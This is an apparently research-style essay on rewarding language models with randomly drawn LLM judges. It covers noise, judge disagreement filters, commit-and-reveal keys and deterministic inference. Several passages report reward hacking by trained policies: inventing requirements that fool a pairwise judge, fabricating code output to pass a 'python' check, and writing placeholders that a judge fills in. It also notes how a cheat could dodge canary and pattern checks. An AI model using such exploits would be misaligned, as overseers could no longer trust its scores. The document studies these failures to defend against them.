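Random ordering usually cancels only part of a judge's position bias. Suppose the first position multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 4 and the second divides them by 4. A better answer with true odds of 3 to 1 should win 75 percent of the time, but it wins 92 percent of the time in the first position and 43 percent in the second, for an average of 68 percent. Two equally good answers still win half the time each, and a better answer still wins more often than a worse one, but by a smaller margin than it should. If the judge always chose the first answer, random ordering would give every answer a 50 percent chance of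 winning, and the comparison would carry no information about quality.

Randomizing the order of the answers also doesn't stop exploits in the text. The study that found the fake-policy exploit included a second experiment, in which the judge compared answers in pairs. The policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. Swapping the two answers only moves the invented requirements to the other position.

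### What a second opinion adds

Drawing one judge and averaging them all give the same expected score, but only asking several judges about the same answer shows where they disagree. Liu and colleagues built a training method called RaRE that uses these disagreements.

In the simplest version, two judges rate each answer and the program averages their ratings. If the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the program replaces that answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group. This makes its advantage zero, so the answer has no effect on training.

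A fuller version also uses each judge's confidence. The program reads the probability that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, rather than a single rating, and calculates the mean and variance of the rating. It then gives each judge a weight of 1/(1 + variance), so a judge that splits its probability between 2 and 5 counts for less than one that puts nearly all of it on 4.

These are the HealthBench scores after training. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, later regraded some of them.

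| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 | not reported |
| Same mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | not reported |
| Same weighting, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

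Plain averaging did not beat the better judge. As in the pool with xVerify, mixing a good judge with a worse one gave a result between the two. A random draw between Gemini and DeepSeek would, on average, reward the same answers as averaging does, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better than 0.307.

Dropping disagreements raised the score to 0.347, but this is weak evidence that the filter beats DeepSeek alone. The confidence intervals overlap, and DeepSeek alone scores higher when GLM-5.3-Flash grades the answers. Combining the same filter with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini gave 0.295, well below either judge alone.

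The results also changed erratically with the filter's threshold. On the set of 1,000 questions, dropping no answers gave 0.314, dropping 2 percent gave 0.273, and dropping 5 percent gave 0.330. It's hard to see why removing 2 percent should hurt so much and removing 5 percent should help. Differences between training runs could explain much of this pattern.

The full version has better support. It came first under both graders, and its confidence interval on HealthBench lies entirely above those of the single judges. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that Liu and colleagues say is not significant.

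### Four ways to combine verdicts

The rules for combining judges differ in which exploits they stop. Suppose three judges each accept or reject an answer. The table shows the reward and the number of judge calls, assuming the program stops calling judges once the result is certain.

| Rule | Calls per answer | One judge accepts | Two accept | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1 | 0.33 on average | 0.67 on average | 1 |
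| Mean | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreement filter | 2 or 3 | no effect | no effect | 1 |

With three judges, a majority vote stops an exploit that fools only one of them but gives a full score to an exploit that fools two. Taking the minimum score stops both. None of the rules stops an exploit that fools all three judges, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues still found reward hacking when they combined several reward models.

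The same columns apply to correct answers. If one overly strict judge rejects a correct answer, the majority vote still gives it full reward, but taking the minimum score gives it none. On hard problems, where correct answers are rare, taking the minimum could remove much of the reward the policy needs to learn from.

The disagreement filter penalizes both exploits and correct answers less than the minimum does. Suppose a group of eight responses has two correct answers that all the judges accept, five failures that they all reject, and an exploit that fools one judge. With the minimum, the exploit scores 0 and gets an advantage of −0.58, so the policy learns to produce it less often. With the filter, its advantage is zero. But if one judge notices a dangerous error that the others miss, the filter discards that warning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

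Two judges may also disagree only because one is stricter. In four additional runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and filtered out about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4o mini had rated 99.6 percent of those answers higher than DeepSeek had. One of them argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. When the same judge gives the lower rating in nearly every disagreement, taking the lower rating amounts to using that judge alone, which would take half the calls.

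### When the extra calls are worth paying for

Asking every judge makes sense when their calls are a small part of the budget. In the RaRE experiments, querying both DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini about all 6,400 answers in a run cost $4.46. Drawing one of the two for each answer would have saved about $2.23 but lost all information about where they disagreed. Using GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 per run and produced a lower score, 0.335.

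Judging long recordings is much more expensive. At the prices Sun and colleagues report, having both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judge a million recordings would cost about $129,000, while a random draw between them would cost about half as much. A draw is therefore easier to justify for long recordings, provided neither judge is clearly better.

The program could also get a second opinion with fewer calls by drawing two different judges from a pool of four and accepting an answer only if both do. An exploit that fools one of the four would never pass, and one that fools two would pass one time in six, compared with one in two under a single draw. The program would need to call the second judge only when the first accepts. On hard problems, where judges accept about a fifth of all answers, that averages about 1.2 calls per answer. However, a correct answer that one of the four judges wrongly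 rejects would pass only half the time, compared with three quarters under a single draw.

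## How much does the randomness cost the training signal?

Drawing a judge at random makes the scores noisier. How much this slows training depends on how far the judges differ and on whether the answers that GRPO compares are scored by the same judge.

### Noise within judges and spread between them

A judge may score the same answer differently from one reading to the next. Write μ<sub>*j*</sub> for the average score that judge *j* gives an answer over many readings, and σ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>2</sup> for the variance of those readings. If the program draws the judge at random, the variance of the score is:

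Var(score) = E<sub>*j*</sub>[σ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>2</sup>] + Var<sub>*j*</sub>[μ<sub>*j*</sub>]

The first term is the variance within judges and the second is the variance between them. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 within judges and 0.2 between them. A single fixed judge has a variance of 0.01, while independent draws have a variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With five times the variance, the program needs about five times as many answers to reach the same precision.

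That factor assumes answers of equal quality. A policy's answers usually vary in quality, which adds variance whether or not the judge changes. If their quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, changing the judge raises the total variance only from 0.10 to 0.14, and the program needs 1.4 times as many answers.

A designer can measure both terms by having every judge score the same answers twice. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the variance within judges is half the rate at which a judge's two verdicts on the same answer disagree. When Sun and colleagues reran their judges, 6 to 9 percent of verdicts changed, which would correspond to a variance of about 0.03 to 0.045.

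The spread between judges also has two parts. Some judges are more lenient and score every answer higher, which adds noise but no information about which answer is better. Judges also differ in taste, so they rank answers differently, and this difference is the reason for having a pool.

### Why answers in a group should share a draw

Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by 0.1, and a lenient judge scores everything 0.4 higher than a strict one. If the program flips a coin to choose the judge for each answer, the four possible combinations of judges are equally likely.

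| Judge for X | Judge for Y | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0.1 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 0.1 |
| Lenient | Strict | 0.5 |
| Strict | Lenient | −0.3 |

The worse answer wins in 25 percent of pairs. If the program draws one judge for both answers, the worse answer never wins.

X's average lead is 0.1 whether the draw is shared or separate, so training on raw scores would still favor X, only more slowly. GRPO weakens the signal further because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight answers where one is better by 0.1 and the rest are equal, the better answer gets an advantage of 2.65 with a shared draw. With a separate draw for each answer, differences in leniency inflate the standard deviation, and the better answer's advantage averages only 0.42.

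Using the same draw for both answers cancels differences in the judges' leniency but not in their taste. Suppose the variance between judges is 0.04, with 0.03 from leniency and 0.01 from taste. If a judge's taste in one answer is unrelated to its taste in the next, the difference between the two answers' scores has a variance of 0.10 with separate draws and 0.04 with a shared one.

Sometimes a group's answers have to go to different judges, for instance because one judge can't handle the load. The program can then standardize each judge's scores by subtracting that judge's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on a common set of answers. These figures go out of date as the policy changes, so the program has to keep remeasuring them.

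Standardizing works less well for pass-or-fail verdicts. If a lenient judge accepts 80 percent of answers, a pass becomes 0.5 and a fail becomes −2. If a strict judge accepts 20 percent, a pass becomes 2 and a fail becomes −0.5. An answer that only the lenient judge accepts then gets 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which judge is drawn.

Averaging several draws reduces differences in both leniency and taste. If the program draws *m* different judges from a pool of N and averages their scores, the variance is:

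σ<sub>within</sub><sup>2</sup>/*m* + (σ<sub>between</sub><sup>2</sup>/*m*) × (N − *m*)/(N − 1)

With four judges and the figures from the first example, the variance is 0.050 for one draw, 0.018 for two, 0.008 for three and 0.0025 for all four. Drawing a second judge cuts the variance by more than 60 percent.

Small judges make averaging more practical. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as a judge without having it write anything. A simple classifier used the model's internal state to estimate the probability that an answer met a criterion. A policy trained on these probabilities reached a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for one trained on the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long, so a designer could run several small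 judges in the same time. But Xie and colleagues trained the classifier on GPT-4o's labels, and judges trained on the same labels would probably share GPT-4o's mistakes.

### How much random error training tolerates

Other researchers have measured what noise does to training by adding errors to a reliable reward. Their theory starts from a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose it accepts a share ρ<sub>0</sub> of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ<sub>1</sub> of correct ones, and its mistakes are otherwise random. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove that the expected score is:

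E[score] = ρ<sub>0</sub> + (1 − ρ<sub>0</sub> − ρ<sub>1</sub>)R

If both error rates are 20 percent, correct answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct answers still get more reward on average as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

Cai and colleagues point out that if a designer used known error rates to rescale the scores and restore the gap, GRPO's own scaling would cancel the change. They therefore apply their corrections after GRPO's scaling.

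Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short programming problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems, with the fraction of unit tests passed as the reward, and evaluated the model on 90 others with correct tests. In the main experiment, they reversed, with some probability, every test result for a group of sixteen answers. Without noise, the best score averaged 90.0 percent. Reversing 20 percent of groups lowered it by 0.4 points, 30 percent by 2 points, 40 percent by 8 points and 50 percent by 30 points. Each noise level had three to six runs, and the uncertainty at 20 percent was about two points either way.

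Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)A, which has the correct sign as long as *p* is below one half. Errors that affect answers separately can instead reorder the answers within a group. At an error rate of 10 percent, the best scores were 89.1 and 89.3 percent for two kinds of error that the whole group shared, and 86.4 and 85.4 percent for two kinds that varied between answers. This gap agrees with the arithmetic for lenient and strict judges, but its size is uncertain because three of the four conditions had only two runs each.

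Hard problems may explain part of the gap. If all sixteen answers to a problem are wrong, a correct verifier gives them equal scores, and the group has no effect on training. If the verifier makes the same error on all sixteen, the scores are still equal and the group still has no effect. But if the verifier has an independent 10 percent chance of error on each answer, at least one wrong answer passes in 81 percent of such groups, and GRPO strongly reinforces it.

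Tolerance for noise also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 percent without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent noise. Another study in the survey found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study omitted GRPO's usual clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points. A designer therefore can't assume that a noise level that was safe for one model and setup will be safe for another.

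### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors occur regardless of what the policy writes, but systematic errors depend on features of the answer. The policy learns to avoid features that lead the verifier to wrongly reject answers, so those errors become rarer, but it learns to produce features that lead the verifier to wrongly accept answers, so those errors become more common.

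In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on long sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, building one flaw into the verifier in each run. The table shows the percentage of new sums that the trained models solved on one attempt.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
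|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10 percent of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

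The last two flaws look alike but led to different behavior. With "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but they stopped improving because every answer now earned full marks. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so they lost the ability to do the sums.

A flaw's initial error rate didn't predict how much damage it did. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. Wrong rejections were less harmful, even at a very high rate. A verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

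Language-model judges can make equally exploitable errors. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, using a judge that compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ...". The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and accepted the proposal. Salimi and colleagues call wrongly accepted answers the main driver of reward hacking. They replaced the judge with a panel of models that debate each proposal. On 177 expert-labeled examples, this raised the share of accepted proposals that deserved acceptance from 85 to 100 percent. They also used those examples to choose the design, so the panel may do worse on new exploits.

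One of the arithmetic experiments comes close to testing a random pool. Egashira and colleagues made the "python" flaw work only some of the time, as it would if only some judges in a pool had it. When the flaw worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. When it worked 50 percent of the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

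Honest work may have prevailed because it came to earn more reward than the trick. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 percent, well above the 50 percent that the trick earned. On a task where honest accuracy stays below 50 percent, the same trick could still earn more.

Another experiment switched between the flawed verifier and a correct one. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten overcame most of the harm from flaws that had only stopped progress. For "python", one step in ten slowed the collapse, but it took one step in two to prevent it. The models usually kept the trick and combined it with correct work. Once the flawed verifier accepted everything, its steps carried no signal, so the models learned only from the correct verifier's steps. A pool with one sound judge might work the same way, but it would waste most of the answers that the other judges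 score.

### Ties and uniform groups

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often scores tie under different judge instructions. Their tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group with identical scores, and their uniformity rate is the share of groups whose scores are all identical. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the group.

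They trained two small Qwen models on medical and science questions, with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The larger gpt-oss-120b then graded the trained models on four test sets. The usual judge considered one criterion per call and wrote a short critique before deciding whether the answer met it. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time.

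| Change to the judge | Tie rate | Uniform groups | Trained models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates each criterion from 0 to 10 | Lower in 8 of 8 settings | Fewer in 7 of 8 | Higher in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Considers all criteria in one call | Higher in 7 of 8 | More in 8 of 8 | Lower in 10 of 16 |
| Gives its verdict before the critique | No consistent change | No consistent change | Higher in 12 of 16 |

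A result of 10 out of 16 is weak evidence, since a fair coin would do at least that well 23 percent of the time. Ratings helped more consistently when gpt-oss-20b was the judge. Scores were higher with ratings in seven of eight comparisons, rising from 0.557 to 0.589 on one science test. In accuracy tests, that judge's ratings agreed with stronger judges less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, so finer distinctions between answers may have mattered more than accuracy. The third change improved training without consistently reducing ties, so ties can't explain all the differences.

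Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout puts all the criteria in one call, which saves money. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, doing so with the small judge lowered one medical score from 0.266 to 0.239 and made the judge more lenient, especially toward criteria early or in the middle of the list. Dropping criteria creates more ties.

Random draws can also break ties without adding information. Suppose a group contains eight identical answers, and the program draws a lenient or strict judge separately for each. All eight answers would get the same score in fewer than 1 percent of such groups, but any differences would come only from the draw. A low tie rate is therefore useful only if the ranking stays much the same when the program rescores the group with a new draw.

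### Criteria that should always count

Leaving out criteria also weakens them, because a safety criterion that the program drops half the time applies only half the time. Yang and colleagues' poor result at 60 percent dropout may reflect this.

Dropping every ordinary weighted criterion equally often keeps the same average ranking of answers, but GRPO's division can still erase the training signal for one of them. Suppose half the answers in each group include a safety warning worth 3 points but lose 1 point in total on several other criteria, perhaps because they have less room for detail. With the full rubric, the safe answers lead by 2 points, and GRPO gives them an advantage of 1 and the unsafe answers −1. When the program drops the safety criterion, the unsafe answers lead and the advantages reverse. If it drops that criterion half the time and always keeps some of the criteria on which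 the safe answers lose points, the advantages cancel on average and training no longer favors the warning.

The problem also arises when breaking a rule should reduce the score to zero. Suppose an unsafe answer would otherwise score 0.9 and a safe answer scores 0.4. If the rule always applies, the unsafe answer scores 0. If it applies half the time, the unsafe answer averages 0.45, which is higher than the safe answer's score.

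Hard requirements should therefore stay outside the draw. Let H be 1 if an answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. If D is the set of other criteria that the program draws, the reward is:

R = H × Σ<sub>*k* in D</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>* / Σ<sub>*k* in D</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>*

Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction between criteria in a dataset for testing judges. Each rubric has two hard criteria for what the prompt requires and four soft ones for quality. They don't test what happens when a program drops either kind. When they compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments, most disagreements were about soft qualities such as clarity and completeness. This suggests that hard criteria need less protection from a judge's personal taste.

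A policy could still exploit fixed requirements, for example by learning wording that leads one judge to mark a warning as present when it isn't. The program can keep the requirement and vary who checks it, for example by asking two judges and setting H to 1 only if both agree that the answer meets it. But if the policy rarely meets the requirements at first, nearly every answer scores zero, and most groups contain only identical scores. A designer may then need to teach the requirements with example answers before this training starts.

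### Does the noise help or only slow learning?

Yang and colleagues compare Rubric Dropout to neuron dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one part. They think the noise acts as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting the quirks of its training signal, rather than merely slowing learning.

Most of the evidence from added noise favors the second view. In the arithmetic experiments, all eight runs with random errors ended below the run with a correct verifier. Plesner and colleagues saw a few differences in the other direction. Two runs with 10 percent noise solved 84.1 percent of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4 percent for two runs without noise. They caution that such small differences don't show a benefit and say that regularization remains untested.

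These experiments added random errors to a correct verifier, which had no consistent bias for the policy to exploit. They therefore couldn't have shown the benefit that matters most here, which is making a judge with such a bias harder to exploit. Noise might still do that if it slows the learning of exploits more than the learning of honest work.

Noise can also have the same effect as changing a training setting. When training penalizes drift from the original model, random errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers but not the penalty. If errors reduce that gap from 1 to 0.6 and the program trains on raw scores, the penalty has the same effect as one 1.67 times as strong with no errors. The policy then stays closer to the original model however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy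 when training has a fixed budget or such a penalty.

To tell the two views apart, researchers could plot each run's gold score against its training score instead of the number of steps. The training score should come from the full rubric or the whole pool, so that random sampling doesn't affect it. If noise only slows learning, noisy and noiseless runs will follow the same curve at different speeds. If it regularizes, the noisy run will have a higher gold score at the same training score. Yang and colleagues found a result favoring dropout in a similar comparison, but they had only one run per condition. The test should also include noiseless runs with a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for drift. If one of those follows the same curve as the noisy run, the designer can get the benefit without randomizing the judge.

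## Can a randomized overseer's scores be reproduced and contested?

Drawing the judge at random makes three different needs harder to meet. A developer investigating a failed training run may need to rerun the scoring and get exactly the same number. Someone choosing between two models only needs a repeat of the evaluation to reach the same conclusion within a stated margin of error. A person whose work the overseer rejected needs to know why. A method that meets one of these needs may not help with the others.

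### Draws that someone can replay

Computers usually make random choices with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a developer who keeps the seed can reproduce the same random choices.

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues compute each seed by hashing the prompt's identifier together with the training step. A hash function produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Anyone with the code and the identifiers can therefore check a run by working out which criteria counted at step 200, but they can also predict which criteria will count at step 300. This did no harm in the experiments, because the policy saw neither the code nor the step number. It would matter if the policy were an agent that could read the training files,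 or if outside companies were submitting answers to a public evaluation.

A keyed hash adds a secret key to the input. With a pool of four judges, the program could compute:

judge = H(key, round, submitter, question) mod 4

The last step is to divide by four and take the remainder. Anyone who holds the key can replay every draw years later, but no one else can predict the next draw, even after seeing thousands of earlier ones.

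The formula leaves out the answer's text so that rewording the answer can't trigger a new random draw. But someone who keeps revising one answer then faces the same judge throughout the round and can learn its quirks, so the designer also has to limit resubmissions.

### Committing to the key in advance

The key's holder knows every draw before it happens. A company that runs an evaluation and also enters its own model could tailor each answer to the judge that will score it, or try new keys until its model came out ahead. Cryptographers have a standard remedy, called commit and reveal:

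1. Before the deadline, the operator picks a long random key and publishes its hash.
2. Submitters hand in their final answers.
3. The operator draws the judges with the key and publishes the scores.
4. The operator reveals the key, and anyone can check it against the published hash and recompute every draw.

Nobody can feasibly work backward from a secure hash to a long random key, so step 1 does not reveal the key. The operator also cannot feasibly find a second key with the same hash and switch to it later. The key has to be long because a submitter could find a six-digit one by hashing all million possibilities.

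The operator could still test many keys before publishing a hash and keep one that favors its own model. The program can prevent this by combining the key with a number that nobody controls and that becomes public only after the deadline, such as a national lottery result. The operator could also refuse to reveal a key that would expose it, so the rules should void any round that ends without a reveal. Once the key is public, the next round needs a new one.

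### What to publish and what to hide

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Under the same principle, an overseer's operator would publish the judges, their prompts, the criteria, the program that makes the random draw and the odds, and keep only the key secret. The operator can replace a leaked key in seconds, but would have to find and test new judges to replace a leaked pool. Publishing the pool also lets outsiders look for flaws the judges share and report them.

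A random choice of judge is much easier to guess than a cipher's key, since a guess at which of four judges will score an answer is right a quarter of the time. An opponent who knows the pool can also search for an answer that all four judges accept, and no key protects against that. Keeping the judges secret might delay the search, and an operator may reasonably want the delay. But secrecy shouldn't be the main protection, because it ends when the names leak and does little against a policy in training, which adapts to the judges' scores without knowing their names.

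### Why the same judge can return a different score

Replaying a random draw selects the same judge, but that judge may not give the same verdict. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

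Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics chips add numbers. One user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model writes and everything after it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests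 took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, software for running language models, adopted the method. Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server's output fell by 56 percent when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent.

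CoRun, their alternative, keeps the fast routines but fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then generates all the answers in batches padded to a constant size. This produced 15 to 324 percent more output per second than the batch-invariant routines. In a test with 32 prompts on each of three models, every output was identical whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch. Those outputs were at most eight tokens long, though, far shorter than a judge's critique, so for longer texts the guarantee depends on the paper's mathematical proof. The method suits a developer scoring many answers at once, but when a server has only one request, most of the padded batch is wasted work.

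CoRun's guarantee also requires the same model weights, settings, seed, hardware, software and division of the model among chips. A developer who rents a judge through a company's interface controls few of these. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 percent.

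Verdicts may be hardest to reproduce when the judge writes out its reasoning. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts, at temperature 0 and with a fixed version of the judge. On a rerun, 18 to 21 percent of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed when the judge reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2 to 7 percent when it gave only a verdict.

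The verdict-only judge was steadier, but not necessarily better. With the standard judging criteria, it declared a tie on 43.5 percent of prompts, compared with 18.5 percent for the judge that reasoned. Its prompt also left out several other instructions, such as the one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. In a separate test on 54 code repositories, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found that making a judge explain itself before scoring raised its exact agreement with reference scores from 42.6 to 51.9 percent.

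### What to log

Hosted models can also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to test an older version of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew it during the study. Some models don't accept the most repeatable settings. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, one of the models it tested, rejects requests with the temperature set to 0.

A developer who wants to rerun scores exactly should prefer judges whose weights are available to download, keep a copy, and log the following for every score:

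- the key, the formula and its inputs, and the judge and criteria they selected;
- the judge's exact version, its full prompt, the order of the answers and the sampling settings, including any seed;
- the type and number of chips, how the software divides the model among them, the software versions and the batching method;
- the judge's complete output, and the score the program extracted from it.

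If a company hosts the judge and later retires the model, the judge's complete output may be the only evidence left. The complete output also reveals errors that a log of scores would hide. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimizer that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for each one. Because human ratings averaged close to 3, the judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the broken prompt.

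### Steady conclusions from unsteady verdicts

Many individual verdicts can change with little effect on the overall score. In three identical runs, Yorke's judge gave the candidate model 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, but 56 changes favored the candidate and 49 favored its rival, so they mostly canceled. Still, a one-point error matters when models have similar scores. The same three runs ranked the candidate 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

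Changing the judge can have a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari rechecked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that tested them.

Choosing the overseer at random adds to this variation. Suppose judges differ in leniency with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. If the program draws one judge for a whole evaluation, the system's score will have an error of about 5 points. If it draws separate judges for two equally good systems, their scores will differ by about 5√2, or 7 points, by chance. Drawing a new judge for each of 400 questions reduces the error in one system's score to 5/√400, or 0.25 points.

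| How the program draws judges | Error in one system's score | Error in the gap between two systems |
|---|---|---|
| One judge per evaluation, separate draws | 5 | 7.1 |
| One judge for both evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| New judge for each question, separate draws | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| New judge for each question, same for both systems | 0.25 | 0 |

The figure of 0.25 depends on the judges' offsets being independent from one question to the next. If the program instead assigns one judge to each of ten topics of 40 questions each, it makes only ten independent draws, and the error is 1.6 points. The table also leaves out differences in taste. If a judge's score for a single answer typically differs from the pool's mean by 30 points, drawing a new judge for each of 400 questions still leaves an error of 1.5 points. All of these figures measure distance from the pool's average, which may be wrong.

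When comparing systems, it is best to draw a new judge for each question and have that judge score every system's answer to it. Using a single judge throughout both evaluations also cancels the effect of the judge's leniency, but any preference it has for one system's style then affects all 400 questions. The designer can give every system the same judges by leaving the submitter out of the hash formula. A system that enters after the operator has revealed the key can't fairly join the old round, so the operator should draw again with a new key and rescore the earlier entrants' saved answers.

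Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing the uncertainty. For a randomized overseer, each run should use a new key. Repeating the evaluation with the old key would select the same judges and show only how much their answers vary from run to run.

Reported results should also use the full rubric. Suppose an answer meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria. Its full score is 0.7, but its score on a random five of the ten could range from 0.4 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Yang and colleagues drop criteria only in training and always use the whole rubric for evaluation. Their judge still grades the dropped criteria, so a developer can also log the full score during training without any extra grading. If the budget allows, a final evaluation can average the scores of all the judges, which removes the variation caused by choosing a judge at random.

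### Checks that involve no chance

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for taking final authority away from the judge. It describes a system that automatically improves prompts. Every proposed change must pass fixed checks before a language model reviews it. The checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still works with the scoring program. The reviewer can't overrule a rejection. The evaluation also includes "canary" questions that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

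Such checks are easy to reproduce, and anyone can see why a change failed. They also take almost no computing power, so there is no need to save money by running only a few of them at random.

The fixed checks achieved less than the paper's count of 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds of improvement suggests. Six of the 13 changes passed every check and the reviewer, and were undone only because scores fell when the system reran the evaluation, which relies partly on language-model judges. Another was the placeholder prompt, which according to the paper only a human audit caught. Two others exceeded a limit on examples that was stricter than the one in the optimizer's instructions.

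The main objection, which the paper concedes, is that an opponent can study a fixed check and find a way around it. The paper's search for forbidden instructions matches only known wording, and a careful cheat could fail the canary question on purpose. The system also gives the optimizer the exact reason a change failed and allows up to three attempts, so a change that passes on the third may be an improvement or may only have been adjusted to pass the checks.

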